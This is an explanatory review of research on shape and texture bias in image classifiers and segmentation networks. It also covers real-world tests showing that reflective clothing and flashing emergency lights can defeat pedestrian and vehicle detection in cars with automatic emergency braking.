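shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network classifies 20 images by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 0.25. People classified the images mostly by shape and convolutional networks mostly by texture, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues later ran the same test on a wide range of networks (*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, 2025). The convolutional networks VGG-19 and ResNet-101 scored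 0.12 and 0.18, a standard vision transformer scored 0.46, and a few large transformers scored slightly above 0.5.

### Removing one cue at a time

A choice between conflicting cues may only show which cue is more conspicuous in that image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network could prefer texture when the cues conflict and still depend on shape in normal photographs. They also criticise the design of the test by Geirhos and colleagues. The texture cues included colour and pieces of outline. These cues covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture a larger area, and convolutional networks add up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

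Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes, and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid scrambles the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from an alphabetical grid of class names. Twelve networks received the same images.

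The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MobileNetV3 (small, convolutional) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
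| ViT (transformer) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with captions) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and almost three quarters under the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend chiefly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness.

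The two treatments differed greatly in strength, however. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, using local variation and fine detail for texture and the match of edges for shape. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, whereas the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more from shuffling simply because shuffling removed more. A stronger blur would not have solved this problem, since it cut texture to 35% but also cut shape to 66%. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. They chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so the results apply to easy images.

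Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In an image 224 pixels wide, each piece of the fine grid is about 37 pixels across, enough to hold an eye or a patch of fur. The arrangement of edges over that distance could be called either shape or texture. When shuffling broke up these small-scale patterns, the older networks' performance fell much more than people's.

### Objections to both tests

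Kim and colleagues criticise both experiments, mainly the older one. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in its images and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people cannot tell what a texture represents, a network's failure to name it is weak evidence that the network relies more on shape.

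The score does not show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to a preselected set, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages correspond to a shape bias of 0.16 with all classes and 0.40 with the preselected set. The networks named the texture more often both times, which supports the direction of the 2019 finding more than its size.

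They object that Burgert and colleagues' suppression test does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The first objection is consistent with the filter leaving half of the texture in place. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report the loss for each cue separately, along with the original accuracy.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Convolutional networks correctly named 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The test measures how well networks can use each cue when it is clear. Because the shape and texture images come from different classes, it cannot show which cue networks use for an object that has both, such as a van.

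The most useful cue also varies with the task. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with one whose filters have gaps between their weights, so that each covers a wider area and favours shape. They retrained only the last layer of each. The shape-favouring network was slightly better at recognising traffic signs, with 85.8% correct against 84.7%, but much worse at dog breeds, with 45.0% against 71.5%. Burgert and colleagues trained one network design on different kinds of image, and found that networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on local shape, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A bias measured on images of cats and elephants may therefore not apply to a network trained on street scenes.

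### Separating the cues in a street scene

Driving systems often use segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. This suits things like road surface and vegetation, which have no compact outline. The usual score is intersection over union. For the class "road", this is the number of pixels marked as road in both the prediction and the correct labels, divided by the number marked as road in either. If the network finds 80 of 100 road pixels and wrongly marks 20 others as road, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Averaging over all classes gives the mean intersection over union.

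The cue-conflict test is hard to apply to street images because a street contains many objects and surfaces, so there is no single shape to set against a single texture. Heinert and colleagues therefore use a method they call cue decomposition. They make two versions of each street image, one with little texture and one with little shape, and score the network on both.

To remove texture, they use edge-enhancing diffusion, which treats colour in an image like heat in a metal plate. At each of 5,792 steps, a little colour flows between neighbouring pixels. It flows freely along an edge but slowly across it, so the grain of a surface evens out while strong outlines remain. The rate of flow across an edge is

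*g* = 1 / √(1 + *d*²/κ²)

where *d* is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next and κ is a constant, set to 1/15. The rear edge of the pale van in the earlier example had a size of 140 on a scale of 255, so *d* is 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a preliminary smoothing step, *g* is 0.12, and colour crosses the edge at 12% of the full rate. Across a faint ripple of 5 units in the paintwork, it flows at 96%.

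The formula responds to contrast and does not distinguish outlines from other edges. With 150 units of stray light, the contrast at the van's edge falls to 45 and *g* rises to 0.35, so the treatment blurs the outline almost three times as fast. In glare, a bold stripe painted on the van's side would survive better than the van's outline.

To remove shape, Heinert and colleagues scatter 32 random points over the image and assign every pixel to the nearest point. This divides the image into 32 straight-sided cells, a pattern called a Voronoi diagram. They fill each cell with a piece from a random place in the same image and move the correct labels along with the pixels, so they can still score the network's answer. Asphalt, leaves and car paint remain, but they are mostly no longer arranged as a street.

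The final step combines the two scores. Let *Q*ₛ be the network's score on the smoothed images, which keep shape, and *Q*ₜ its score on the shuffled images, which keep texture. Let *s* and *t* be the averages of these scores over all the networks in the comparison. The shape index is

*S* = (*Q*ₛ/*s*) / (*Q*ₛ/*s* + *Q*ₜ/*t*)

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the transformer SegFormer scored 0.392 on smoothed images and 0.400 on shuffled ones. The published results imply that *t* is about 1.40 times *s*, so multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by *t* gives

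*S* = (1.40 × 0.392) / (1.40 × 0.392 + 0.400) = 0.549 / 0.949 = 0.58

The convolutional network PSPNet scored 0.154 and 0.366, which gives an index of 0.37. A value of 0.5 means that a network balances the cues as the average network in the group does, not that it relies on them equally. The same network would receive a different index in a different group.

Heinert and colleagues take success on shuffled images as evidence that a network uses texture, while Burgert and colleagues take failure on them as evidence that it relies on shape. Both inferences depend on how the images are shuffled. ResNet-101 kept 86% of its accuracy on photographs that Heinert and colleagues divided into 32 irregular cells, but the basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% when Burgert and colleagues shuffled 36 squares. The two studies also used different networks and scoring rules, but Heinert and colleagues found that square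 pieces were very hard for some networks and almost trivial for others, so they chose irregular ones.

### Shape reliance and resistance to damage

Heinert and colleagues also damaged the street images by reducing their contrast, blurring them, adding noise and applying two other filters. The table's last column gives the share of its original score that each network kept, averaged over the types of damage.

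| Network | Backbone type | Original score | Smoothed | Shuffled | Shape index | Kept under damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETR | transformer | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| SegFormer | transformer | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | transformer | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mask2Former, ResNet-101 | convolutional | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
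| FCN | convolutional | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| DeepLabV3+ | convolutional | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| PSPNet | convolutional | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The transformers did about twice as well as the convolutional networks when texture was missing. The two versions of Mask2Former have the same design but different backbones, and the transformer version has a higher shape index and copes better with damaged images. Pathak and colleagues had also found that the backbone largely determined how well a detector handled such images.

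Across all the segmentation networks tested on Cityscapes, the shape index had a rank correlation of 0.67 with resistance to damage, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The correlation rose to 0.81 when the shuffled images had smaller cells. Part of this correlation comes from the method itself, because blur removes much the same detail as the diffusion. The correlation was only 0.13 for a filter that keeps fine detail and removes the broad areas of light and dark.

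The relation is also hard to see within each type of backbone. Among the transformers in the table, SETR has the highest shape index but the lowest resistance, and the convolutional networks all kept between 40% and 43% regardless of their shape index. These are only some of the networks in the study, but they suggest that the correlation comes largely from the gap between transformers and convolutional networks, which differ in many ways besides their use of shape.

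For image classifiers, by contrast, the best predictor of resistance was the average of their scores on smoothed and shuffled images, divided by their score on the original images. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with resistance, compared with 0.71 for the shape index. A classifier that could use either texture or shape alone was therefore likely to be more resistant than one that relied more on shape.

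Training experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. Heinert and colleagues trained classifiers of the same design on either photographs repainted in the style of paintings, to encourage use of shape, or shuffled photographs, to encourage use of texture. The classifiers trained on repainted photographs were more robust to image damage but less accurate on clean images. However, repainting also exposes a network to more variety, and Burgert and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can improve robustness without changing shape bias.

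### Near-infrared cameras and synthetic training images

Near-infrared cameras record light just beyond the visible range. They can monitor a driver in a dark cabin using a lamp whose light people can't see, and researchers also test them on streets. Most outlines are preserved in their images, but surfaces look different. Leaves, for example, reflect near-infrared light strongly and appear bright.

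In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) trained three segmentation networks on colour images from the video game GTA 5 and tested them on real streets in Seoul, where two aligned cameras had recorded each scene in colour and in near-infrared. DeepLabV3+ scored 37.9 out of 100 on the colour images and 22.0 on the near-infrared ones. SegFormer fell from 40.9 to 29.5, and Mask2Former only from 61.7 to 59.4. The objects and their positions were the same in both versions, so the losses came from the changed appearance of surfaces. The test does not separate the effect of losing colour from that of changed texture.

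Stillger and colleagues then used cue decomposition to compare networks trained on synthetic images with networks trained on real near-infrared images. A lower shape index means that a network relies more on texture relative to shape.

| Network | Cabin, real training | Cabin, synthetic training | Street, real training | Street, synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
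| SegFormer | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mask2Former | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the cabin, training on synthetic images shifted all three networks towards texture relative to shape, though Mask2Former hardly changed. DeepLabV3+ lost most of its ability to use shape, scoring 34.9 on smoothed cabin images after training on real images but 6.8 after training on synthetic ones. It got no better at using texture, as its score on shuffled images also fell, from 8.4 to 6.3.

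In street scenes, only SegFormer shifted towards texture. The shape index of the other two models rose because their scores fell even more steeply on shuffled images than on smoothed ones. The surfaces they had learned from a colour video game evidently helped little in near-infrared. A model's shape index can therefore rise because texture helps it less, even if it uses shape no better.

To narrow the gap between synthetic and real images, Stillger and colleagues used an image generator to give the training images a near-infrared look, and repainted randomly chosen cells in the style of paintings to make surface patterns less reliable guides. The best combination of these changes raised DeepLabV3+'s score on real streets from 21.6 to 50.4, compared with 67.0 for training on real images. They attribute such gains to a better balance between texture and shape, but here the shape index fell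 slightly, from 0.43 to 0.39. DeepLabV3+ had become better at using both cues, as its scores on smoothed and shuffled images both roughly doubled.

Most of the improvement was in large areas such as road, sky and vegetation. For people, DeepLabV3+'s score rose only from 0.2 to 1.7, and the score of Mask2Former's best version fell from 20.4 to 14.4. These figures are uncertain because people made up less than 0.04% of the labelled pixels in the Seoul images, but they are not grounds for expecting the method to help with pedestrians.

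### An altered stop sign in three kinds of weather

A road sign allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can change the sign's surface and the weather separately. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this in the CARLA simulator in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors, including two versions of YOLO, processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the detectors' confidence scores and required an average of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

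In clear weather, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance with an ordinary sign, but was only about 0.40 at that distance with a sign whose contrast, texture and colour had been altered. With the altered sign, the average was also unstable, dropping from about 0.65 to 0.15 within three metres of travel before recovering. The alteration is the likely cause, since the weather was clear both times, but the sign changed in three respects at once, so the result cannot be attributed to texture specifically.

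A second run combined the altered sign with what Vassilev and colleagues call severe sun glare. The average at the stopping distance was again about 0.40. However, they set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which they elsewhere equate with night, so the run is poor evidence about glare. In a third run, with dense fog and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, the average fell to about 0.02. Fog alone also lowered the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, in an unaltered sign, so much of this drop could have occurred without the alteration. Separating the causes would require testing an ordinary sign in the same fog and light, and a sign with a new surface pattern but its usual colour and contrast.

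## Reflective clothing and automatic braking at night

Researchers have also tested how an object's surface affects braking in real cars, by dressing a mannequin in different clothes and recording whether the cars braked for it. The cars had automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection, which warns the driver of an imminent collision with a person and brakes if the driver does not react.

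Automatic braking for pedestrians has long worked worse in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared the same car models with and without it. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. In about 650 crashes with detailed records, the system lowered the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads.

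Newer cars do better in night tests. In a 2019 test by the American Automobile Association (AAA), four models approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h on an unlit track at night and hit it in all 16 runs. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeats the test with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same models, which avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs. The Toyota Camry avoided it in all five of its runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one.

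### Four outfits and three light levels

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 for IIHS. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road. The mannequin wore black clothing, black with a highly reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, or white. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The researchers tested every combination with low beams, and also tested black clothing on the unlit road with high beams.

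In 167 trials, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2% (one collision). The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage by which each car reduced its speed before impact. A value of 100% means the car always stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
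|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | – |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | – |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | – |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | – |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

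Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips. The contrast with plain black clothing is clearest for the Mazda, which slowed by 30% to 84% for that clothing under the same lights. The evidence of a contrast for the Honda comes only from the lit crosswalks. On the unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether the strips made its braking worse.

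The Subaru's one collision also involved the strips. IIHS reports that the car lost more than 80% of its speed in that run, but this looks like a confusion with the 82% average in the table, which includes runs in which the car stopped completely. If that average covers five runs, four speed reductions of 100% and one of about 10% would produce it. A 10% reduction in the collision also fits the 98% average that Kidd and Spivey report for all 53 Subaru trials, whereas an 82% reduction would have given an average of almost 100%. The best of the three systems therefore probably barely slowed the car in one run with the strips too.

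Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials for each condition and side of the road, with an average of just over two, and did no statistical tests. With so few runs, a single stop can change an average substantially, which may be why the Honda appears to do worse for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. The averages of zero are more reliable, because they mean that the car failed to slow in every run, and each car was tested with the strips about a dozen times.

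### Why the strips help people

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. Drivers sit just behind their headlights, so retroreflective strips on clothing look very bright to them. But drivers cannot tell what an object is from its brightness alone. Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research showing that strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints help because people are very good at recognising human movement. As a person walks, the strips on the ankles and knees swing in a fixed relation to one another, and a driver recognises this pattern as a person walking even when the body between the strips is invisible.

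Recognizing a person from reflective strips depends on movement over time. A detector that processes one frame at a time receives only a still image of several short bright bars on a dark background. The tracker compares frames, but it can't recognize a person from bars that the detector has discarded. Kidd and Spivey guess that the systems may have registered the strips as a segmented form instead of a complete human one, but they say the cause is unclear.

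### Possible causes inside the car

The Mazda braked for black clothing but not for black clothing with reflective strips. A simple lack of contrast cannot explain this, because the strips add strong edges to the image and remove none. Either the strips made the rest of the body harder for the camera to record, or the extra edges changed how the later layers processed the body.

The camera's exposure could produce the first effect. If the camera shortens its exposure because the strips are bright, the faint edge between black clothing and a dark background may fall below an early filter's cut-off, as the van's edge did at a quarter of the exposure. Saturation of the strips would matter less because they contain little detail, but light scattered from them inside the lens could obscure the limbs next to them.

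The Mazda's results count against this explanation. The reflective jacket covered the whole upper body and should have returned more light than a few narrow strips, yet the Mazda slowed by 53% to 62% for it, and on the unlit road it did better with the jacket than with plain black. A jacket makes one large bright shape, while strips make many small ones, so a broken outline fits the Mazda's results better than excessive brightness does. The Honda did not slow for either reflective outfit but slowed sharply for white clothing on lit crosswalks, which would fit a problem with very bright surfaces. The two cars may have failed for different reasons. Testing a mannequin with matt white tape in place of the reflective strips would help to separate the two explanations, because the tape would keep the pattern and remove most of the glare.

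The training data could also be a cause. If few of the people in a network's training images wore reflective strips at night, the network had little chance to learn what such people look like. The images would have included many other bright bars lit by headlights, such as marker posts, barriers and signs, and the network would have learned that these are not people.

The error could also have occurred after the detector. To prevent needless braking, developers may require a high confidence score or several consecutive detections before the car acts. If detections of the mannequin always fell just short of that requirement, the results would be the same as if the detector had never found it. Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' speed and position and filmed the road and the instrument panel, but they had no access to the detectors' output, so their data cannot show which stage failed.

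### Two of the cars had radar

Adding radar may not solve the problem, even though radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes and works as well at night as by day. Two of the three systems in the test combined it with a camera. Kidd and Spivey do not say which two, but IIHS had described earlier versions of two of the cars in 2022. The 2020 CR-V had a camera and radar, and the 2019 Forester had only cameras. If the 2023 Forester still had no radar, the cars with radar were the Honda and the Mazda, the two that did not respond to the strips.

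Fitting a radar is therefore not enough. The strips are unlikely to have hidden the mannequin from the radar, so the weakness was probably in how the cars used the echo. Radar also detects metal covers, posts and parked cars, so a system may brake for a pedestrian only after the camera has identified one. Such a system won't brake if the camera misses the pedestrian, whatever the radar measures. The camera's limitation is then still what ISO calls a single-point insufficiency, even though the car has a second sensor.

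Other designs use radar more effectively. In the night tests that IIHS described in 2022, the two best of eight SUVs, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, both combined radar with a camera. Three others with the same combination, including the CR-V, did about as well as the two cars without radar. A Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone performed the same in the dark as in daylight, but it had the worst daytime result of the group. These mixed results do not settle the argument over Tesla's removal of radar from its cars.

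### Tests with real workwear

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent yellow or orange clothing rather than on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether the brighter fabric would preserve the wearer's outline. In its 2025 test, AAA addressed this by dressing the mannequin in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips that met the US standard for high-visibility clothing (ANSI Class 3). Each car made five runs in each outfit, with low beams and no street lighting.

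| Car | Braked, ordinary clothing | Braked, workwear | Avoided, ordinary clothing | Avoided, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The four cars avoided the mannequin 13 times when it wore workwear and 12 times when it wore ordinary clothing. But the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five workwear runs, while it braked in three runs with ordinary clothing. With so few runs, this could be chance, since all three braking runs would be with ordinary clothing one time in 12 even if clothing made no difference. But the result agrees with what IIHS found in another Honda, and it suggests that fluorescent fabric does not solve the problem.

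In daylight, the Accord stopped for the same workwear in all five trials, so the outfit's shape and colour alone did not make the system fail. Fluorescent fabric gets much of its brightness from daylight. At night it dims while the reflective strips shine in the headlights, so the mannequin looks more like the one wearing strips on black clothing.

In October 2026 ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, published a night test of a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult mannequin in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all failed to recognise it or reacted much too late when it wore standard workwear. All six also recognised a child mannequin in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes coped when the child, which ran out from behind a parked car, had reflective clothing and a school bag. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má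 chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports that even the Mercedes sometimes warned late or braked only partly for the adult in workwear.

Unlike a vest, workwear has reflective strips on the legs as well as the torso. dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that ADAC's experts suspect strips close to the ground confuse the systems. The Mazda's behavior fits this suspicion, since it slowed for a reflective jacket but not for strips on the limbs. But the school bag also changed the child's outline, so the strips may not fully explain the failure in the child's case.

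ADAC attributes the problem more to how the software classifies road users than to the sensors, and expects updates could often fix it. According to Auto.cz, the group included cars with only cameras and cars that also had radar, so no single type of sensor explains the failures. But ADAC, like IIHS, observed the cars from outside and did not establish the cause in any of them. ADAC also tested each car at the highest speed at which it had avoided the mannequin in ordinary clothing. This left almost no time to spare, so even a small delay in detection could lead to a collision.

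ADAC still recommends reflective clothing because it judges that the benefit of being visible to drivers is much greater than the risk that the clothing will interfere with automatic braking. David Kidd gave similar advice after the IIHS test, in an interview for Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025).

### Test mannequins and narrow design

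Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve its systems. Honda promised to analyse the results closely but called the testing "non-standard". In the standard IIHS test, the mannequin wears a black shirt and blue trousers. In that test, the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating for braking at night, and the Forester "superior", the highest. IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night.

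Kidd and Spivey suspect that the mannequins contribute to the problem. A technical standard specifies how they must look to cameras and other sensors, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. A manufacturer that adjusts its system until it brakes reliably for this figure may produce one that works for little else. The Honda's results only partly support this, because it did better with white clothing, which the standard mannequin does not wear, than with black. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations add outfits that change both the mannequin's visibility and its outline.

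Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety stars, has acknowledged the wider problem. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system tuned to a narrow set of tests can score highly and then do worse after small, realistic changes. Since January 2026, ratings have therefore included "robustness layers", which vary the standard scenarios. One layer varies the pedestrian's appearance, and a working draft gives reflective and dark clothing as examples.

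It has little influence on the rating, though, because all the robustness layers together count for about 10% of the score for frontal collisions. Manufacturers submit their own data on appearance and Euro NCAP does not check it on the track, so Palao and colleagues concede that this part of the assessment is not fully independent. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out track checks for frontal collisions that vary speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare, but not clothing. Since July 2026, the law has required all newly registered cars in Germany to have emergency braking with pedestrian detection, but dpa-AFX notes that the requirement does not extend to pedestrians in reflective clothing.

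## Flashing emergency lights and unstable car detection

Flashing emergency lights constantly change the camera image, whereas the reflective strips in the night tests looked much the same from frame to frame. A camera may record a police car clearly in one frame and lose part of it in flare a moment later. In 2025 Feldman, Shams and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu, measured how this affects a detector's confidence score. They call the effect PaniCar, or EpileptiCar in an earlier version of the work. They studied it because Teslas running Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles in 16 recorded crashes.

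### One car with its lights off and then on

The researchers filmed a car with a blue flasher for 60 seconds, turning the flasher on halfway through. They repeated this with seven commercial cameras and a smartphone. The commercial cameras were one from a Tesla Model 3, one from a manufacturer they do not name, and five dashcams. They then ran every frame through four public detectors: YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

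The scores were mostly high and steady with the flasher off but swung widely with it on, and SSD's score for the car dropped below 0.4 at times. In the Tesla footage, SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with the lights on. The two frames come from different halves of the recording, and the researchers chose only the first at random, so the pair shows how far the score can fall but not how often it does.

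The type of flasher strongly affected detection. The researchers tested seven flash patterns from a blue unit and seven from a red-and-blue unit. In the Faster R-CNN results they highlight, the blue unit did little harm, and the detector still found the car in about 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With the red-and-blue unit, a fifth of the frames scored below 0.4.

### Evidence that the light causes the swings

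Feldman and colleagues attribute the drops to flare that changes the car's colours in the image. The colour distributions of the two Tesla frames clearly differed, but flare also lowers contrast and covers edges, and comparing two frames cannot separate these effects. In a later test, the score swung widely under blue, yellow and red lights alike, so no particular tint seems to be responsible. The researchers did not record the early layers' responses, so it remains unclear whether edges disappeared there or deeper layers failed to recognise an oddly coloured car.

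The timing of the swings is better evidence. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, showed a peak near 1.3 Hz in the confidence scores of all four detectors, but only while the flasher was on. The researchers then measured the flasher's light with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, and found the same frequency. The peak also appeared with white, silver, yellow and red cars. Filming at 24 to 120 frames per second did not change the size of the swings, so they probably did not come from a mismatch between the flashes and the camera's frame rate.

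Detection confidence fluctuated more in darkness. The researchers placed a phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta with a flasher on its roof and made ten recordings as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in complete darkness. Even the lower score would have passed a threshold of 0.5, so the detector would have continued to detect the car at this distance.

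Longer exposures made the score less stable, as expected if the camera collects more of the flash. Raising the ISO setting, which amplifies the sensor's signal, made it more stable. Saturation alone cannot easily explain the ISO result, because amplification should saturate more pixels. Perhaps the dim bodywork gained enough contrast to make up for the extra flare.

Faster R-CNN's average score also varied with distance and, over the tested range of 3 to 30 metres, was highest at 10 metres. Closer up, the lights saturated much of the image, and further away the flare hid the car. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, the detector missed the car. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs nearly 50 metres to stop even under hard braking, so the distances that matter most on a motorway are beyond the tested range.

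### How a flickering score delays braking

At 1.3 Hz, a flash cycle lasts 0.77 seconds, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 21.4 metres in that time. If the car's camera records 26 frames per second, each cycle spans 20 frames and the car moves 1.07 metres per frame. In a hypothetical example, the detector's score for a stationary police car is 0.9 for eight frames of every cycle, then 0.6 for three, 0.3 for six and 0.6 for three. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the police car in 14 consecutive frames and misses it in the next six. With a threshold of 0.8, it reports the police car in eight frames and misses it in 12.

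Now suppose the system brakes only after five consecutive detections. If the detector works steadily, the system confirms the police car on the fifth frame. With the flicker, the worst case is a police car that comes into range when only four good frames remain in the cycle. Six missed frames follow, the count starts again from zero, and confirmation comes on the 15th frame, which is ten frames late. In general, if the detector misses *m* frames per cycle and the rule requires *n* detections in a row, the longest extra delay is

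*m* + *n* − 1 frames

provided that a cycle contains at least *n* good frames in a row. The last column of the table gives the impact speed of a car that would have stopped just short of the police car with steady detection, assuming that it brakes at 8 m/s².

| Threshold | Detections required in a row | Longest extra delay | Extra distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 frames | 6.4 m | 36 km/h |
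| 0.5 | 5 | 10 frames | 10.7 m | 47 km/h |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 frames | 16.0 m | 58 km/h |
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 frames | 12.8 m | 52 km/h |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 frames | 17.1 m | 60 km/h |
| 0.8 | 10 | never confirmed | – | 100 km/h |

These are worst cases, and a car that arrives at the start of a stretch of good detection loses no time. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but lets through more false detections. A rule that requires five detections within the last ten frames, instead of five in a row, would also tolerate more missed detections.

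The delay is less than two thirds of a second in every row except the last. In that row, the rule requires more consecutive detections than are possible with the flashing lights, so the system never brakes, even though the detector reports the police car in 40% of the frames.

### Why trackers did not fill the gaps

Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN and found that the confidence signal dipped just as before. They conclude that tracking does not compensate for the lost detections, although a tracker should help because it can keep a confirmed object through a few missed frames. The evidence is thin because it consists of plotted scores from one dashcam recording. If a tracker simply passes on the detector's score, a dip in that score does not show whether the tracker lost the car.

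There is still good reason to expect trouble. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small devices, describes how a brief miss can grow into a longer one. If the software deletes a confirmed object after one missed frame, the object returns only as a tentative one and needs several new detections before it reappears in the output. *Albireo* therefore keeps a confirmed object for a short time if its last real detection scored at least 0.5. Keeping objects for longer, five or eight frames, reduced accuracy because outdated boxes remained in the output.

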